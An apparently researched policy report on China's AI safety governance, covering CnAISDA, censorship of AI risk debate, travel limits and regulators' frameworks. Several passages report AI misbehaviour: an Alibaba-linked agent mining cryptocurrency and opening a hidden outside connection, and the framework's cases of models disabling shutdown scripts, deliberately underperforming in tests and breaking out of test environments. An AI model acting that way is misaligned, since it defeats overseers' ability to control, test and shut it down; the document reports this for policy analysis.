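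The idea had surfaced in public that June, when Chinese scientists on a panel in Beijing welcomed the prospect of a Chinese institute. In July the Third Plenum called for a system to supervise AI safety, and several groups then competed to become the national institute. Organisations with similar names appeared in Shanghai and Beijing, along with websites that claimed to represent a national institute. Zeng, who led the Beijing organisation, showed the United Nations a slide in September that mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", a literal translation of CnAISDA's eventual Chinese name. This competition, as well as any indecision, therefore helps explain the long official silence after the plenum.

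A network let the government avoid choosing between them. It also meant officials didn't have to decide which ministry would control a new agency, when several wanted to lead on AI. Canada, France and India had already built their institutes out of existing organisations, so China could do the same without seeming less serious than other countries. A network also had no power over Chinese developers, which the leadership wanted to grow quickly after DeepSeek's success. Singer and colleagues conclude that the government probably backed CnAISDA mainly to take part in global discussions, while its founders were truly worried about catastrophe.

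The founders presented CnAISDA in Paris on 11 February 2025, on the sidelines of the AI Action Summit. Vice-premier Zhang Guoqing was in the city as Xi's special envoy, but Geopolitechs' *notes from the paris ai action summit* describes the government delegation as low-key and credits the announcement to research institutions. Xue chaired the launch. He said that CnAISDA would help implement Xi's governance initiative and represent China in dealings with foreign institutes, according to *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), an account by Xue's own Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua.

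### What CnAISDA is and what it has done

CnAISDA has eight founding members. Tsinghua, Peking University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute do academic research. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai AI Laboratory are state-backed laboratories. CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) are linked to the industry ministry. Unlike the other members, CCID had done little international work on AI policy. Singer and colleagues suggest that it might provide administrative support, or speak for industrial development in a group with many safety specialists. Zeng's Beijing institute is not a founding member, but he belongs to CnAISDA's group of experts through the Institute of Automation.

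The founders tailored the name to each audience, putting "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese. The website appeared only in English.

CnAISDA has no known power to inspect a developer, demand a test or delay a release. At its launch it appeared to have no staff or budget of its own, and its address and telephone number were at Tsinghua. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an update from the autumn of 2025, found that it still lacked its own staff and budget. Britain's institute, by comparison, started with £50 million a year and over 100 staff. In July 2026 Asia Society described CnAISDA as a network that did not test models itself, though several of its members did. The US government has put one of those members, the Beijing Academy, on a trade blacklist, which makes technical work with Americans harder.

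When CnAISDA launched, Fu said it had government support, but no official confirmed this until July 2025. Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre at the National Development and Reform Commission, then told a session at the World AI Conference that several institutions had founded it "with the support of the government". His statement suggests that the commission was involved, but it does not establish which ministry, if any, supervises CnAISDA.

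That session was CnAISDA's first big event after Paris, and the first of the conference's main sessions to deal explicitly with safety. CAICT's head, Yu Xiaohui, warned that people could misuse AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. CnAISDA also released an updated set of voluntary company commitments, which asked companies to prevent risks "in frontier fields", without defining them, and to take part in international dialogue. Concordia AI counted five new signatories beyond the original 17, but AI Frontiers says that DeepSeek, one of the 17, was missing from the second round.

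A year later CnAISDA held a closed workshop in Shanghai for more than 70 people, including science officials from foreign embassies. According to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), Yao named misuse, long-term loss of control and "cognitive erosion" as the main risks, and researchers presented methods for testing models. Participants also discussed what role AI safety institutes should have, so that question was evidently still open 17 months after the launch.

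CnAISDA has achieved little beyond meetings and documents. It may be more valuable to its founders for the standing it gives them. A professor who represents China abroad has a better claim on officials' time at home, and CnAISDA's members are among the obvious candidates if the government ever wants a body with real authority to test frontier models.

### Did CnAISDA influence Xi?

The most specific claim of influence rests on the similarity between two texts written about ten weeks apart. CnAISDA circulated a document in Paris proposing "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. The summary of the April 2025 study session then included calls for technology monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response. ChinaTalk takes the similarity as a sign that the ideas of Yao and Xue were "finding resonance at the very top". Singer and colleagues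 write more cautiously that the group may be influencing the leadership.

The resemblance is weaker in Chinese. CnAISDA's Chinese text has no "thresholds", only a call for early warning (预警) about such systems. The two texts therefore share just one word, an ordinary one that official documents had used before.

| Date | Source | Relevant wording | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | China's ambassador at the UN | "risk warning and response mechanisms" | AI, including risks beyond human control |
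| July 2024 | Third Plenum decision | "monitoring, early warning, and risk prevention and control" | Biological safety |
| February 2025 | CnAISDA, English text | "early warning thresholds" | AI that may pose catastrophic or existential risks |
| February 2025 | CnAISDA, Chinese text | Early warning | The same |
| April 2025 | Study-session summary | Monitoring, early warning and emergency response | AI risks in general |

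The simplest rival explanation is that Xi's staff used the state's ordinary vocabulary for emergencies. Sheehan points out that the plenum decision applied much of this vocabulary to biological safety in the same subsection that mentioned AI. MIRI quotes the ambassador using similar language about AI more than a year before CnAISDA existed. The national emergency plan, revised in February 2025, also contained comparable measures. "Early warning" would probably have appeared in the summary even if nobody had read the Paris document, so its appearance is little evidence that anyone did.

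The security services are another possible source. Ten days before the study session, the security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in *Qiushi* that AI was increasing the risks from technology and that China needed to strengthen risk assessment and prevention. The timing doesn't suggest that CnAISDA was the source either. If preparations for the session began in January, as ChinaTalk suggests, they were under way before CnAISDA launched in Paris, though Xi's staff could still have added a phrase in April.

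Both texts might also have drawn on the same people. Xue is the obvious candidate. He is an expert on emergency management who had lectured the Politburo on the subject, and he chaired the Paris launch. The measures in Xi's remarks also resemble some in the 2021 AI ethics guidelines, which Xue's committee probably wrote. If so, part of the "existing language" came from the experts. They would then have influenced Xi slowly, through years of committee work, and the Paris document would be a later product of that work rather than the cause of his remarks.

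Xi's published remarks mentioned neither red lines nor "catastrophic or existential risks", both of which CnAISDA wrote about. This omission counts against the stronger versions of the claim. At most, the experts had persuaded the leadership to prepare for AI emergencies of unspecified severity.

The evidence that would do most to settle the matter is the drafts of Xi's remarks, or an internal report from Xue or Yao with a leader's comment on it. The text of Zheng's lecture would also help, as would an account by someone who helped to prepare the session. Without these, outsiders should look for rarer phrases. If a central document adopted thresholds for dangerous capabilities that only CnAISDA's members had previously proposed, coincidence would be a much less likely explanation.

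### Whom else the leaders hear

None of these channels forces leaders to listen to experts. The Party chooses the lecturers, ministries choose the committee members, and both can stop inviting someone whose advice is unwelcome. Advisers also know what the leadership wants. Sheehan reports that many of them invoke an old Party saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security, so a scientist who asked China to slow down would be arguing against that saying.

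Companies can reach the leadership without going through the scientists. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, met both Premier Li Qiang and Xi soon after the company released its R1 model in January 2025. Industry also has a regular channel through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which works under the guidance of the industry ministry. SESEC's *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* (2026) lists a serving official and a former vice-minister from that ministry among the attendees at the alliance's February 2026 meeting.

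Security officials rely less on invitations to reach the leadership. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, holds a position in the Party commission above the CAC, and Asia Society expects the CAC's warnings about AI to reach top leaders quickly. The military has teams in cities such as Shenzhen and Xi'an that watch for commercial breakthroughs and report their findings through a separate chain. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that Chen Yixin called in September 2026 for a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks. The scientists in CnAISDA also want such a system, but Chen worries more about deepfakes, foreign influence and cyberattacks than about AI escaping human control, and his ministry would have a say in which risks the system monitored.

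At the World AI Conference in July 2026, a leading safety researcher joked that Xi's comments on safety "could have been written by me". Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) report the joke in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, but they also found that people close to the regulators still understood "safety" mainly as security and control of information. Most leading laboratories treated it as a compliance matter. Regulators' attention may have widened since then. According to a September headline in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, the AI regulator flagged loss of control and biological risks.

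The experts China's leaders choose to hear may not be the ones who know the most about frontier models. Zheng's 2023 talk on machine behaviour covered perception, robustness and how people and machines work together, which would help a leader make decisions about factory robots or self-driving cars. The researchers who test whether a language model can deceive its developers or copy itself work mostly at institutions such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and none of them is known to have lectured to the Politburo.

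## What keeps discussion of AI risk from being frank

Chinese experts can say in public that AI might escape human control or even destroy humanity. Criticising how the Party itself uses AI is much riskier for them, and people who know of a dangerous failure in a Chinese model have strong reasons to keep quiet. Censorship limits what the public reads, career worries limit what officials tell their superiors, and secrecy and travel rules limit what anyone tells foreigners.

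### What censors remove

Private companies do most of the censoring inside China. Batke and Edelson point out in *Service-Level Censorship* that the company running a Chinese app polices messages between its users, which don't pass through the "Great Firewall", the state's barrier against foreign websites. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), WeChat, Weibo and other large platforms adopted AI tools for this work because there were too many posts for human reviewers. Platforms risk punishment for missing forbidden content but risk little by deleting too much, so they have a reason to be stricter than the rules require.

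*The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, Yaqiu Wang's 2026 analysis for the American site Lawfare, describes three kinds of AI article that the state has censored. Some urged the government to allow foreign AI tools, some asked whether China was becoming an "AI island" cut off from the world, and others warned that AI would lower the quality of creative work. All questioned state goals. Qian's *How to Use Banned US Models in China* notes that the government has formally banned only ChatGPT, over its political content, but that Chinese users can't openly access the other leading American models either. Complaining about the quality of AI-made work also conflicts with the AI+ programme.

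None of these articles was about catastrophic risk. Chinese censors are not known to have deleted any article for warning that AI could escape human control.

Yaqiu Wang's most detailed case is that of Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua who criticised facial recognition in Beijing's subway in 2019 and later warned that a proposed national online identity system would greatly expand state control. The authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account, and state media attacked her. Lao was criticising the government's own use of technology, while a scientist can warn about a runaway model without criticising any official. But many Western writers also count a government using AI to make its rule permanent as a catastrophe, and a Chinese scholar could hardly discuss that danger honestly without mentioning the Party.

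People in China can write about some worries over AI, such as scams and lost jobs, especially if they present the subject as responsible governance. The Chinese press widely discussed a court ruling that a company could not dismiss a worker on the grounds that AI had taken over his job. In a KPMG survey, 69 per cent of Chinese respondents said the benefits of AI outweighed its risks, compared with 35 per cent of Americans. Yaqiu Wang warns against taking this acceptance at face value, because the state has dismantled most of the independent groups that could turn private complaints into public pressure. Leaders have also lost a source of bad news that doesn't depend on their own officials.

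Campaigns against gloomy content could in principle suppress warnings about AI. Global Voices' *China's Cyberspace Administration is suppressing 'pessimistic and negative sentiments' online* (2025) describes one that removed accounts with millions of followers and silenced people who advocated a frugal life of "lying flat". Jiang Chenglong's *Monthlong campaign launched to tackle AI misuse and misinformation* (2026) describes another, from February 2026, that covered both the misuse of AI and the "malicious incitement of negative sentiments". But the campaigns that deal with AI mostly target content made with it. According to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026), a four-month campaign that began in April targeted AI-generated disinformation and low-grade "digital swill".

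State-linked media have also published extinction warnings. On 10 September 2026 Guangming Online, the website of a Party newspaper, carried a *Global Times* report headlined as a "doomsday warning" (translated in Cowhig 2026, *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*). It described three Anthropic researchers' fears that AI could destroy humanity within the decade. Editors took little risk in printing this, because the researchers were Americans worried about American companies. The *Qiushi* article published in November is better evidence of what is permitted, because its author gave the warning directly.

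### How Chinese outlets translated Western warnings

Chinese coverage of Western essays on AI shows more precisely what editors think they can print. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) analyses 61 mainland sources on four essays that predict superintelligent AI within a few years. More than 20 sources covered *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others about a race between America and China, and more than 20 covered Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, on the main dangers of powerful AI. Thirteen covered Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which calls for an American "Manhattan Project" for AI. Only six covered *Superintelligence Strategy*, on how states might deter each other from building superintelligence.

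The sources kept most of the essays' argument about risk. About 85 per cent took no position on the essays, and many summarised them carefully. AI Era, a WeChat account with millions of followers, wrote that Amodei saw AI's power as a sword of Damocles over humanity. It also called him "gentle and elegant", although he is a leading supporter of chip controls against China.

Chinese coverage of the essays mainly left out criticism of the Party and, to a lesser extent, the rivalry between China and the United States. Wall Street News, a Chinese financial publisher, translated nearly all of Amodei's essay but left out the paragraph that singles out the Party as a threat. It kept his general warning about authoritarian governments. A headhunting firm's translation replaced the Party's name with "large state entities". Only 43 per cent of the sources mentioned competition between the two countries,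 though it is a central theme of all four essays.

The missing paragraph is stronger evidence of censorship than the percentage, which could have other explanations. A short summary has to leave out a lot, and readers of technology news may care more about machines than geopolitics. AI Frontiers gives a similar explanation for why the essay on deterrence attracted so little coverage.

A Chinese-subtitled video of an interview about the AI 2027 scenario also seems to have cut the risk argument. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, a study of nine items from April 2025, found that the video ran for 46 minutes, while the original interview with two of the scenario's authors lasted three hours. The video left out the parts on misaligned AI and the race with China. The study suggests this was an editorial choice, but the video contains the first four parts of the interview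 in order and nothing after them, so the person who posted it may have just stopped there.

Both studies conclude that writers and editors probably censored themselves. The *AI 2027* website was open to readers in China without special software, even though it describes a coup against the Party and Chinese AI systems that betray it. Some Chinese writers also kept the political content. One called his summary "a science fiction article", which made it safer for him to mention Taiwan and the theft of American models, and a blogger referred to China as "East Big". A central order to remove such material would probably have produced more uniform results. But editors hardly needed one, because they already know that attacks on the Party are forbidden whatever the subject.

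The Party has no settled line on AI risk, which gives established scientists more room to speak but can make junior editors more cautious. These editors have less protection than the scientists and can't know which views the Party will later condemn, so it is safer for them to delete a paragraph that might cause trouble. As a result, Chinese readers can follow much of the technical argument but may miss why foreign authors connect it to the Chinese government.

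These habits may also indicate what the leadership thinks. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* predicts that if Beijing came to see a race to superhuman AI as a national security issue, it would block foreign forecasts more consistently, make domestic discussion more uniform and issue official messages. In May 2026 AI Frontiers found that readers in China could still open all four essays and that the state had no coherent line. Xi's Shanghai speech and the *Qiushi* article have since supplied some official wording. But public discussion has not become uniform, as disagreements among Chinese experts that autumn showed.

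### Do warnings stall on the way up?

Observers usually cite two epidemics as evidence that bad news moves slowly through the Chinese system. In January 2003, health experts in Guangdong province wrote a report on an unusual pneumonia, later called SARS. The report was top secret and reportedly went unopened for three days because nobody authorized to read it was available. State secrecy rules barred local officials from disclosing an outbreak before the health ministry announced it. In April, a military surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, told journalists that Beijing was hiding cases. The leadership then dismissed the health minister and Beijing's mayor, and the city raised its count of confirmed cases from 37 to 339.

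China responded by building an online system that let hospitals report unusual infections directly to the national disease control centre, but the system did not prevent a similar delay in Wuhan at the end of 2019. Hospitals deferred to local health officials, who held back information about the new coronavirus. Police reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues in a private chat group. The city then reported no new cases for more than a week in January, while local and provincial legislators held their annual meetings. Wuhan's mayor later said on state television that a local government could release such information only with authorisation.

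National leaders shared the blame with local officials, because they had received at least part of the warning before the public did and had not shared it. In a speech published by *Qiushi* in February 2020, Xi said he had given instructions about the outbreak on 7 January. On 14 January, the national health minister told provincial officials in a closed teleconference that it was the most severe challenge since SARS, according to internal documents obtained by the Associated Press. The public did not learn until 20 January that the virus was spreading from person to person.

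The comparison fits some kinds of AI warning much better than others.

| | New disease in a city | General warning about future AI | Accident with a Chinese model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows first | Local doctors | Scientists around the world | The developer's staff |
| Who might take the blame | City and provincial officials | Nobody yet | The developer, and officials who funded or approved it |
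| How others could find out | Patients and doctors talk | Through published research | A leak, damage elsewhere, or outside tests of a released model |

Unlike the report that lay unopened in Guangdong, a general warning about future AI doesn't accuse a particular governor of failing at his job, and scientists can make it years in advance from public evidence. Such warnings have clearly reached Xi, who now speaks of preventing loss of control. Leaders may still give them too little weight, but that would reflect their priorities rather than a lack of information.

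An accident is different because those involved may be reluctant to report it. If a company's engineers discovered that an unreleased model had copied itself to outside servers, the company might fear losing its licence or its investors, and the city that had promoted it as a local champion would share the embarrassment. Both would have a reason to look for an innocent explanation before telling Beijing. Discussing the danger in advance might not help much. Chinese scientists had warned about new epidemics for years before 2019, and the government had built a system for reporting them, but this did not ensure prompt reporting when one began. An AI accident could also be easier to hide than a disease, because it might leave no patients and few witnesses.

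The leadership could, however, make AI accidents easier to report. Xi has asked for early warning and emergency response, so an official who passes on bad news can claim to be following Xi's instructions. China's experience with epidemics suggests that this would help only if officials believed Beijing would punish them more severely for concealing an accident than for the accident itself.

There is no documented case of a Chinese official hiding a dangerous AI failure from superiors. The closest evidence is that DeepSeek's R1 model apparently surprised the leadership in 2025. Officials had good reason to report R1 because it was good news, so the surprise suggests that leaders can miss important developments even when no one conceals them.

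### Military secrets and company failures

Outsiders know least about warnings inside the military and the security services. There is no publicly known case of Chinese officials suppressing a warning about a military AI system, but secrecy would hide such a case. The state secrets law, revised in 2024, also requires officials to protect "work secrets", information that isn't a state secret but could cause harm if leaked. This gives officials who are unsure whether a test result is a work secret a good reason not to mention it.

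The regulator also protects the military's public image. In June it punished several accounts for using AI to invent stories about the armed forces, according to Jiang Chenglong (2026) in *China cracks down on AI-generated false military information*. Because the stories were fabricated, the case doesn't show how the authorities would treat an accurate warning.

Companies have commercial and political reasons to hide failures. In 2021 Tencent removed an article by one of its own researchers about the widening gap between Chinese and American technology companies, according to Feng's *Tencent censors article on China's widening tech gap with US*. The article discussed falling valuations and slowing revenue growth, not dangerous AI, while the government was punishing large technology companies. The subject is less sensitive now, at least for some outlets, as Huxiu's column on the gap shows.

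People outside a company have to be careful as well. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Notice on Launching the "Clear and Bright"* campaign (2026) orders a two-month drive against the "malicious hyping" of information about businesses, with the stated aim of improving the online business environment. A blogger who exposed a serious flaw in a Chinese model might worry that its developer would call the post malicious, though no such AI case is known.

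The heads of Chinese AI companies also say less than their American rivals. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, rarely gives interviews. Yaqiu Wang attributes this reserve to experience, especially that of Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, who was long absent from public life after he criticised financial regulators in 2020. Technical reports from Chinese companies can still be candid. At the end of 2025 a team linked to Alibaba published a paper on ROME, an AI agent that had tried to mine cryptocurrency during training and had opened a hidden connection to an outside server, without being instructed to do either. The team learned of this from the company's security alerts and described it in some detail. But the team chose when to publish, and the incident had done little damage.

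A Chinese company that warns foreigners about a danger can be punished if it does not also tell its own government. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, software used around the world, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains it. Chinese rules allowed this, but the industry ministry suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry as well. A Chinese developer that discovered a dangerous ability in its model would probably remember this case before contacting a foreign laboratory.

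### Limits on travel and foreign contact

Restrictions on foreign contact are well documented and have tightened since early 2025. That year, Chinese officials began warning leading AI researchers and executives not to visit the United States, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by GZERO Media (2025). The officials feared that travellers would reveal technical information or that the American authorities would detain them as bargaining chips, but there was no formal ban. The Decoder's *China's Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* describes limits on DeepSeek's staff from the same period, though it was unclear whether the company or the government had imposed them.

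By May 2026 the state's role was clearer. *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that people doing "advanced AI work" at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval to go abroad. China had long held the passports of some academics and managers of state companies, but it had not previously restricted staff at private AI firms to this extent. In September, the Slovenian magazine Monitor reported that the requirement now covered spouses and children, even for short private trips (*Največji strokovnjaki za umetno inteligenco ne smejo potovati v tujino*, "Top AI experts may not travel abroad").

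New border rules took effect that month. They target breaches of export controls and technology trade rules that might endanger industrial or technological security, according to Reuters' *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (2026). Citizens who harm national security while abroad can be barred from leaving China for six months to three years after they return. The bans apply only to illegal activity, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026), so attending a safety conference is not an offence. But an engineer who explains how a model evaded its safeguards may have to reveal how the model works, and might not know in advance whether officials would call that a leak of technology.

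The government seems to want to protect trade secrets and keep talented people, rather than to stop them from discussing catastrophe. The effect on safety talks could still be serious, because the people with first-hand knowledge of the strongest Chinese models need permission to travel. Professors and retired diplomats can attend in their place, but they may know no more about an unreleased model than the foreign participants do.

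Meetings in China avoid some of these problems but can worry foreign guests. Reuters reports that Chinese authorities arrested Min Zin, an American specialist on Myanmar, in June 2026 on national security accusations, and that Washington considers him wrongfully detained. His case was unrelated to AI, but researchers who work on security may well take it into account.

Online contact is getting harder too. Chinese researchers often use virtual private networks (VPNs) to reach blocked foreign sites. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) cites leaked documents suggesting that the Great Firewall has become much better at identifying VPNs. A well-connected institute can probably get official access, but a student or independent researcher may have to break the rules to follow the foreign debate.

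### The charge of containment

Many people in China suspect that American warnings about AI are meant to hold their country back. They have an obvious reason to, because some of the Americans who warn most loudly also want to deny China advanced chips. In the online discussion of *AI 2027*, some commenters thought the paper was meant to influence American policy, and many objected to its portrayal of China as the villain. Others still debated how hard it would be to control advanced AI.

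The charge makes it awkward for a Chinese scientist to agree with an American one. A scientist who says that AI might escape control is naming a danger that Xi has acknowledged, but one who says that Amodei is right to ask for a slowdown may appear to side with a critic of the Party, now that Beijing has rejected a slowdown. In September 2026, the *Global Times* relayed the Anthropic researchers' fears of extinction but attacked Amodei's proposal. No Chinese scientist is known to have lost a job or a platform for endorsing a Western warning, so the pressure is an inference from the political climate.

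Confidence in the state's power can also discourage hard questions. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, suggests that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by switching it off, shutting down the internet and arresting those responsible. China's government could do all this faster than most. These measures would not help much if the system had already copied itself to servers in other countries, but an official who trusts them may never ask for advice about that possibility.

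### What experts say in private

Private meetings let people discuss dangers without having every remark attributed to them. In January 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that scientists and policy experts from the North American developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere had met Chinese experts twice in Geneva in 2023. Tsinghua and other state-backed institutions took part, and attendees said the talks had let both sides discuss the technology's risks. Some Westerners with long experience of China find that officials there engage readily with arguments about engineering and cause and effect, and much less with moral appeals. This may be partly because many Chinese officials trained as engineers.

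Some policy experts expressed interest in a slower pace in conversation with Zhuang and Sheehan, which is the clearest sign that people speak differently in private. Foreigners who read only the sceptical articles published at the time would have missed that interest.

Such accounts deserve some scepticism, because people who organise dialogues want to believe their guests are open with them, and Chinese participants may tell foreigners what they want to hear. Those who attend are also unusually willing to talk. ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not take part in the Geneva meetings, so the Chinese side lacked people building the largest commercial models.

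Even in a very open conversation, participants can compare methods for detecting deception in a model, or discuss a failure without naming the company, but they are unlikely to describe military systems, admit to an unreported accident or criticise how the security services use AI. Experts who speak openly with foreigners are also not necessarily as blunt with their superiors. A professor might tell an American colleague that a slowdown would be wise but leave the idea out of an internal report, or do the reverse. Outsiders rarely see both the conversation and the report.

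### Pressures on candour in the United States

American companies also discourage employees from speaking freely. Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo, who later wrote *AI 2027*, refused to sign. OpenAI dropped the threat after journalists exposed it. Government agencies face political pressure too. In March 2025, soon after the Trump administration took office, *Wired* reported that the US standards agency had removed "AI safety" from the skills it expected of outside researchers working with its AI Safety Institute.

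However, Americans who dissent have far more ways to be heard. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government for rules to slow development. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said publicly that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, where he had also worked, was "acting responsibly". Newspapers reported the accusation within a day, and Chinese state-linked media soon carried warnings from Anthropic's researchers. No engineer at a leading Chinese developer is known to have resigned with a similar public accusation.

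## The ministries and rules that would carry out a commitment

If Beijing promised to limit frontier AI, about a dozen bodies could claim a role in carrying it out. No single body both understands the most advanced models and has the power to stop a company from building one. China already makes developers register their chatbots and test them before release, but the tests mostly concern the content a model produces for the public. The official documents that deal most directly with AI escaping human control are guidance that companies have no legal duty to follow.

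### Who holds which powers

Asia Society calls China's system for governing AI fragmented by design. Since the 2022 Party Congress, Xi has divided responsibility for AI among several senior leaders instead of putting it under one chain of command, and the bodies below them divide it further.

| Body | What it controls | Its weakness as the enforcer of a limit |
|---|---|---|
| CAC | Registration of public AI services, online content, algorithms and data | Steps in at release, not during training |
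| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Industrial policy and technical standards | Promotes the companies it would have to police |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Research funding and innovation policy | Has lost its lead on AI policy |
| National Development and Reform Commission | Economic plans, data centres, chip supply | Is a planning agency with little expertise in models |
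| Ministry of Commerce | Export controls | Higher-ranking bodies can take over sensitive cases |
| Foreign ministry | Talks with other governments | Cannot give orders to the other ministries |
| Ministry of State Security | Intelligence and threats to the state | Works in secret, so outsiders could not check its work |
| Ministry of Public Security | Cybercrime and the security of company networks | Knows networks better than it knows models |
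| People's Liberation Army | Military AI | Answers to no civilian ministry |
| TC260 | Standards for cybersecurity and AI | Most of its standards are voluntary |
| CnAISDA | Contact between Chinese experts and foreign institutes | Has no legal powers and tests no models |

The CAC has the most control over developers, because they need its clearance to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public. Zhuang Rongwen, who has led it since 2018, is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department. His two jobs help explain why the CAC worries so much about the content models produce.

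A limit on training would depend more on the planning commission, which oversees the data centres. The commission has a mixed record with companies. The National Data Administration, which the government set up under the commission in 2023, has tried to list the data that large technology firms hold, but the firms have reportedly resisted.

### Testers without power, regulators without tests

China has institutions that can test a model for dangerous abilities. One is CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that CAICT added deception, self-awareness, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark in February 2026. But according to ChinAI, companies register for the tests by choice and CAICT publicises the results, so a company that expects to do badly can stay away.

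The CAC can insist on a test, but its own specialists say it lacks some of the tests it needs. Wang Zhiwei, a division head at its data and technology centre, said in September 2026 that China urgently needed routine professional checks for contaminated training data, back doors in open-source components and weak safety guardrails. His remarks appear in *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on 央广网, a state broadcaster's website. If the CAC still lacks routine checks on guardrails, it probably has no reliable way to tell whether a model is hiding its abilities during a test.

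The security services could test models in secret. Secrecy matters when testing for hacking and biological capabilities, because the full results would help an attacker. But Asia Society sees no sign that China's technical institutes have arrangements with police-linked bodies for classified testing. Outside testers also seem to work less closely with Chinese laboratories than American government testers do with American ones.

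The United States has a similar gap between expertise and authority. CAISI tests models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others under voluntary agreements, but it can't block a release. In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new head four days into the job because he had worked at Anthropic. An executive order in June set up classified tests of models' hacking skills, but developers still choose whether to hand over a model before release. The United States does have one advantage, in that its nuclear security agency has examined Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting since 2024 to see whether they could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. The CAC can stop a public launch, which American testers can't do, but it is poorly equipped to judge the worst dangers.

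### Three editions of one framework

TC260 has issued an *AI Safety Governance Framework* every September since 2024. The CAC supervised the third edition, and research bodies and companies helped write it, according to the official announcement, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

| Edition | On AI escaping human control | Also new |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2024 | Future AI might gather resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with people for control | A first official list of AI safety risks |
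| 2.0, September 2025 | The same might follow a sudden "leap" in intelligence; preventing loss of control becomes a principle | A system for grading risks; more on the misuse of open-source models |
| 3.0, September 2026 | AI already shows signs of improving itself, and some models have deceived testers or refused to shut down | Separate categories for agents and robots |

The first two editions of China's AI Safety Governance Framework describe self-copying and the pursuit of power as things a future system might do. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares the first edition to a "declaration" of goals and principles.

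TC260's third edition, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), now treats part of the danger as present. Its preface says AI already shows a self-accelerating trend of recursive self-improvement, and calls for vigilance over whether the technology's speed and direction will exceed what people can foresee and control. TC260 then says that models may depart from what their developers expect by taking system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceiving evaluators, hiding their real abilities or refusing instructions.

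A box in the text describes cases from industry reports, including one in which a model told to shut down altered or disabled the shutdown script and carried on with its task. Other models detected that they were being tested and deliberately did worse. In a third case, a model broke out of its test environment and into a real outside system. This resembles OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, though TC260 names no company. Because TC260 relied on these reports and not on its own experiments, the cases show which evidence Chinese officials now accept. Much of that evidence comes from abroad.

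The third edition also calls for research into common guidelines for catastrophic AI risks. But it makes innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务), and its list of inherent safety risks includes foreign export controls that could cut off China's supply of chips. A ministry could therefore cite the document to promote Chinese hardware, and a scientist could cite it to argue for restraining self-improving AI.

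None of the three editions is law. In 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a transcript of a state television interview, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng calls the third edition a yardstick that regulators can use to measure a company. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) reports Wen's remarks in English, including that regulators "may follow" it. A developer that needs the CAC's goodwill has some reason to comply. But a yardstick does little to stop a company that wants to train a dangerous model and hasn't yet asked the CAC for anything.

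### What developers must do before release

The firmest duties come from the 2023 rules on generative AI. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), a provider must register any model that could sway public opinion or mobilise people, and pass a security assessment before launch. The provider must show, among other things, that the model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination and respects individual rights.

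A national standard from April 2025 explains what the assessment in the binding rules involves and how to do it. The standard covers 31 categories of risk, from forbidden content to unfair commercial practices and unreliable service, and sets numerical thresholds for the tests. Providers don't strictly have to follow it.

Zhang and colleagues think China could extend this procedure to catastrophic risks. Regulators already examine models before release and use numerical thresholds, so they could add tests of whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen. Zhang and colleagues want China to require *frontier safety policies*, in which a developer states in advance what it will do if a model crosses a dangerous threshold. California and New York have passed laws with similar requirements.

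This would work well for a level 3 ban on releasing certain capabilities. It would do much less to limit development, because the assessment comes after the company has trained the model. A company that used a powerful model only inside its laboratory, for example to design the next one, might never have to register it.

### Agents, emergencies and the missing AI law

The May 2026 guidelines, under which developers should be able to stop a misbehaving agent, come closer to addressing the problem of control. They also give users the final say over an agent's decisions, according to The Straits Times. That is much harder to honour when an agent takes thousands of small steps an hour than when it books one flight, and a user who approves all the steps in advance has the final say formally but not in practice.

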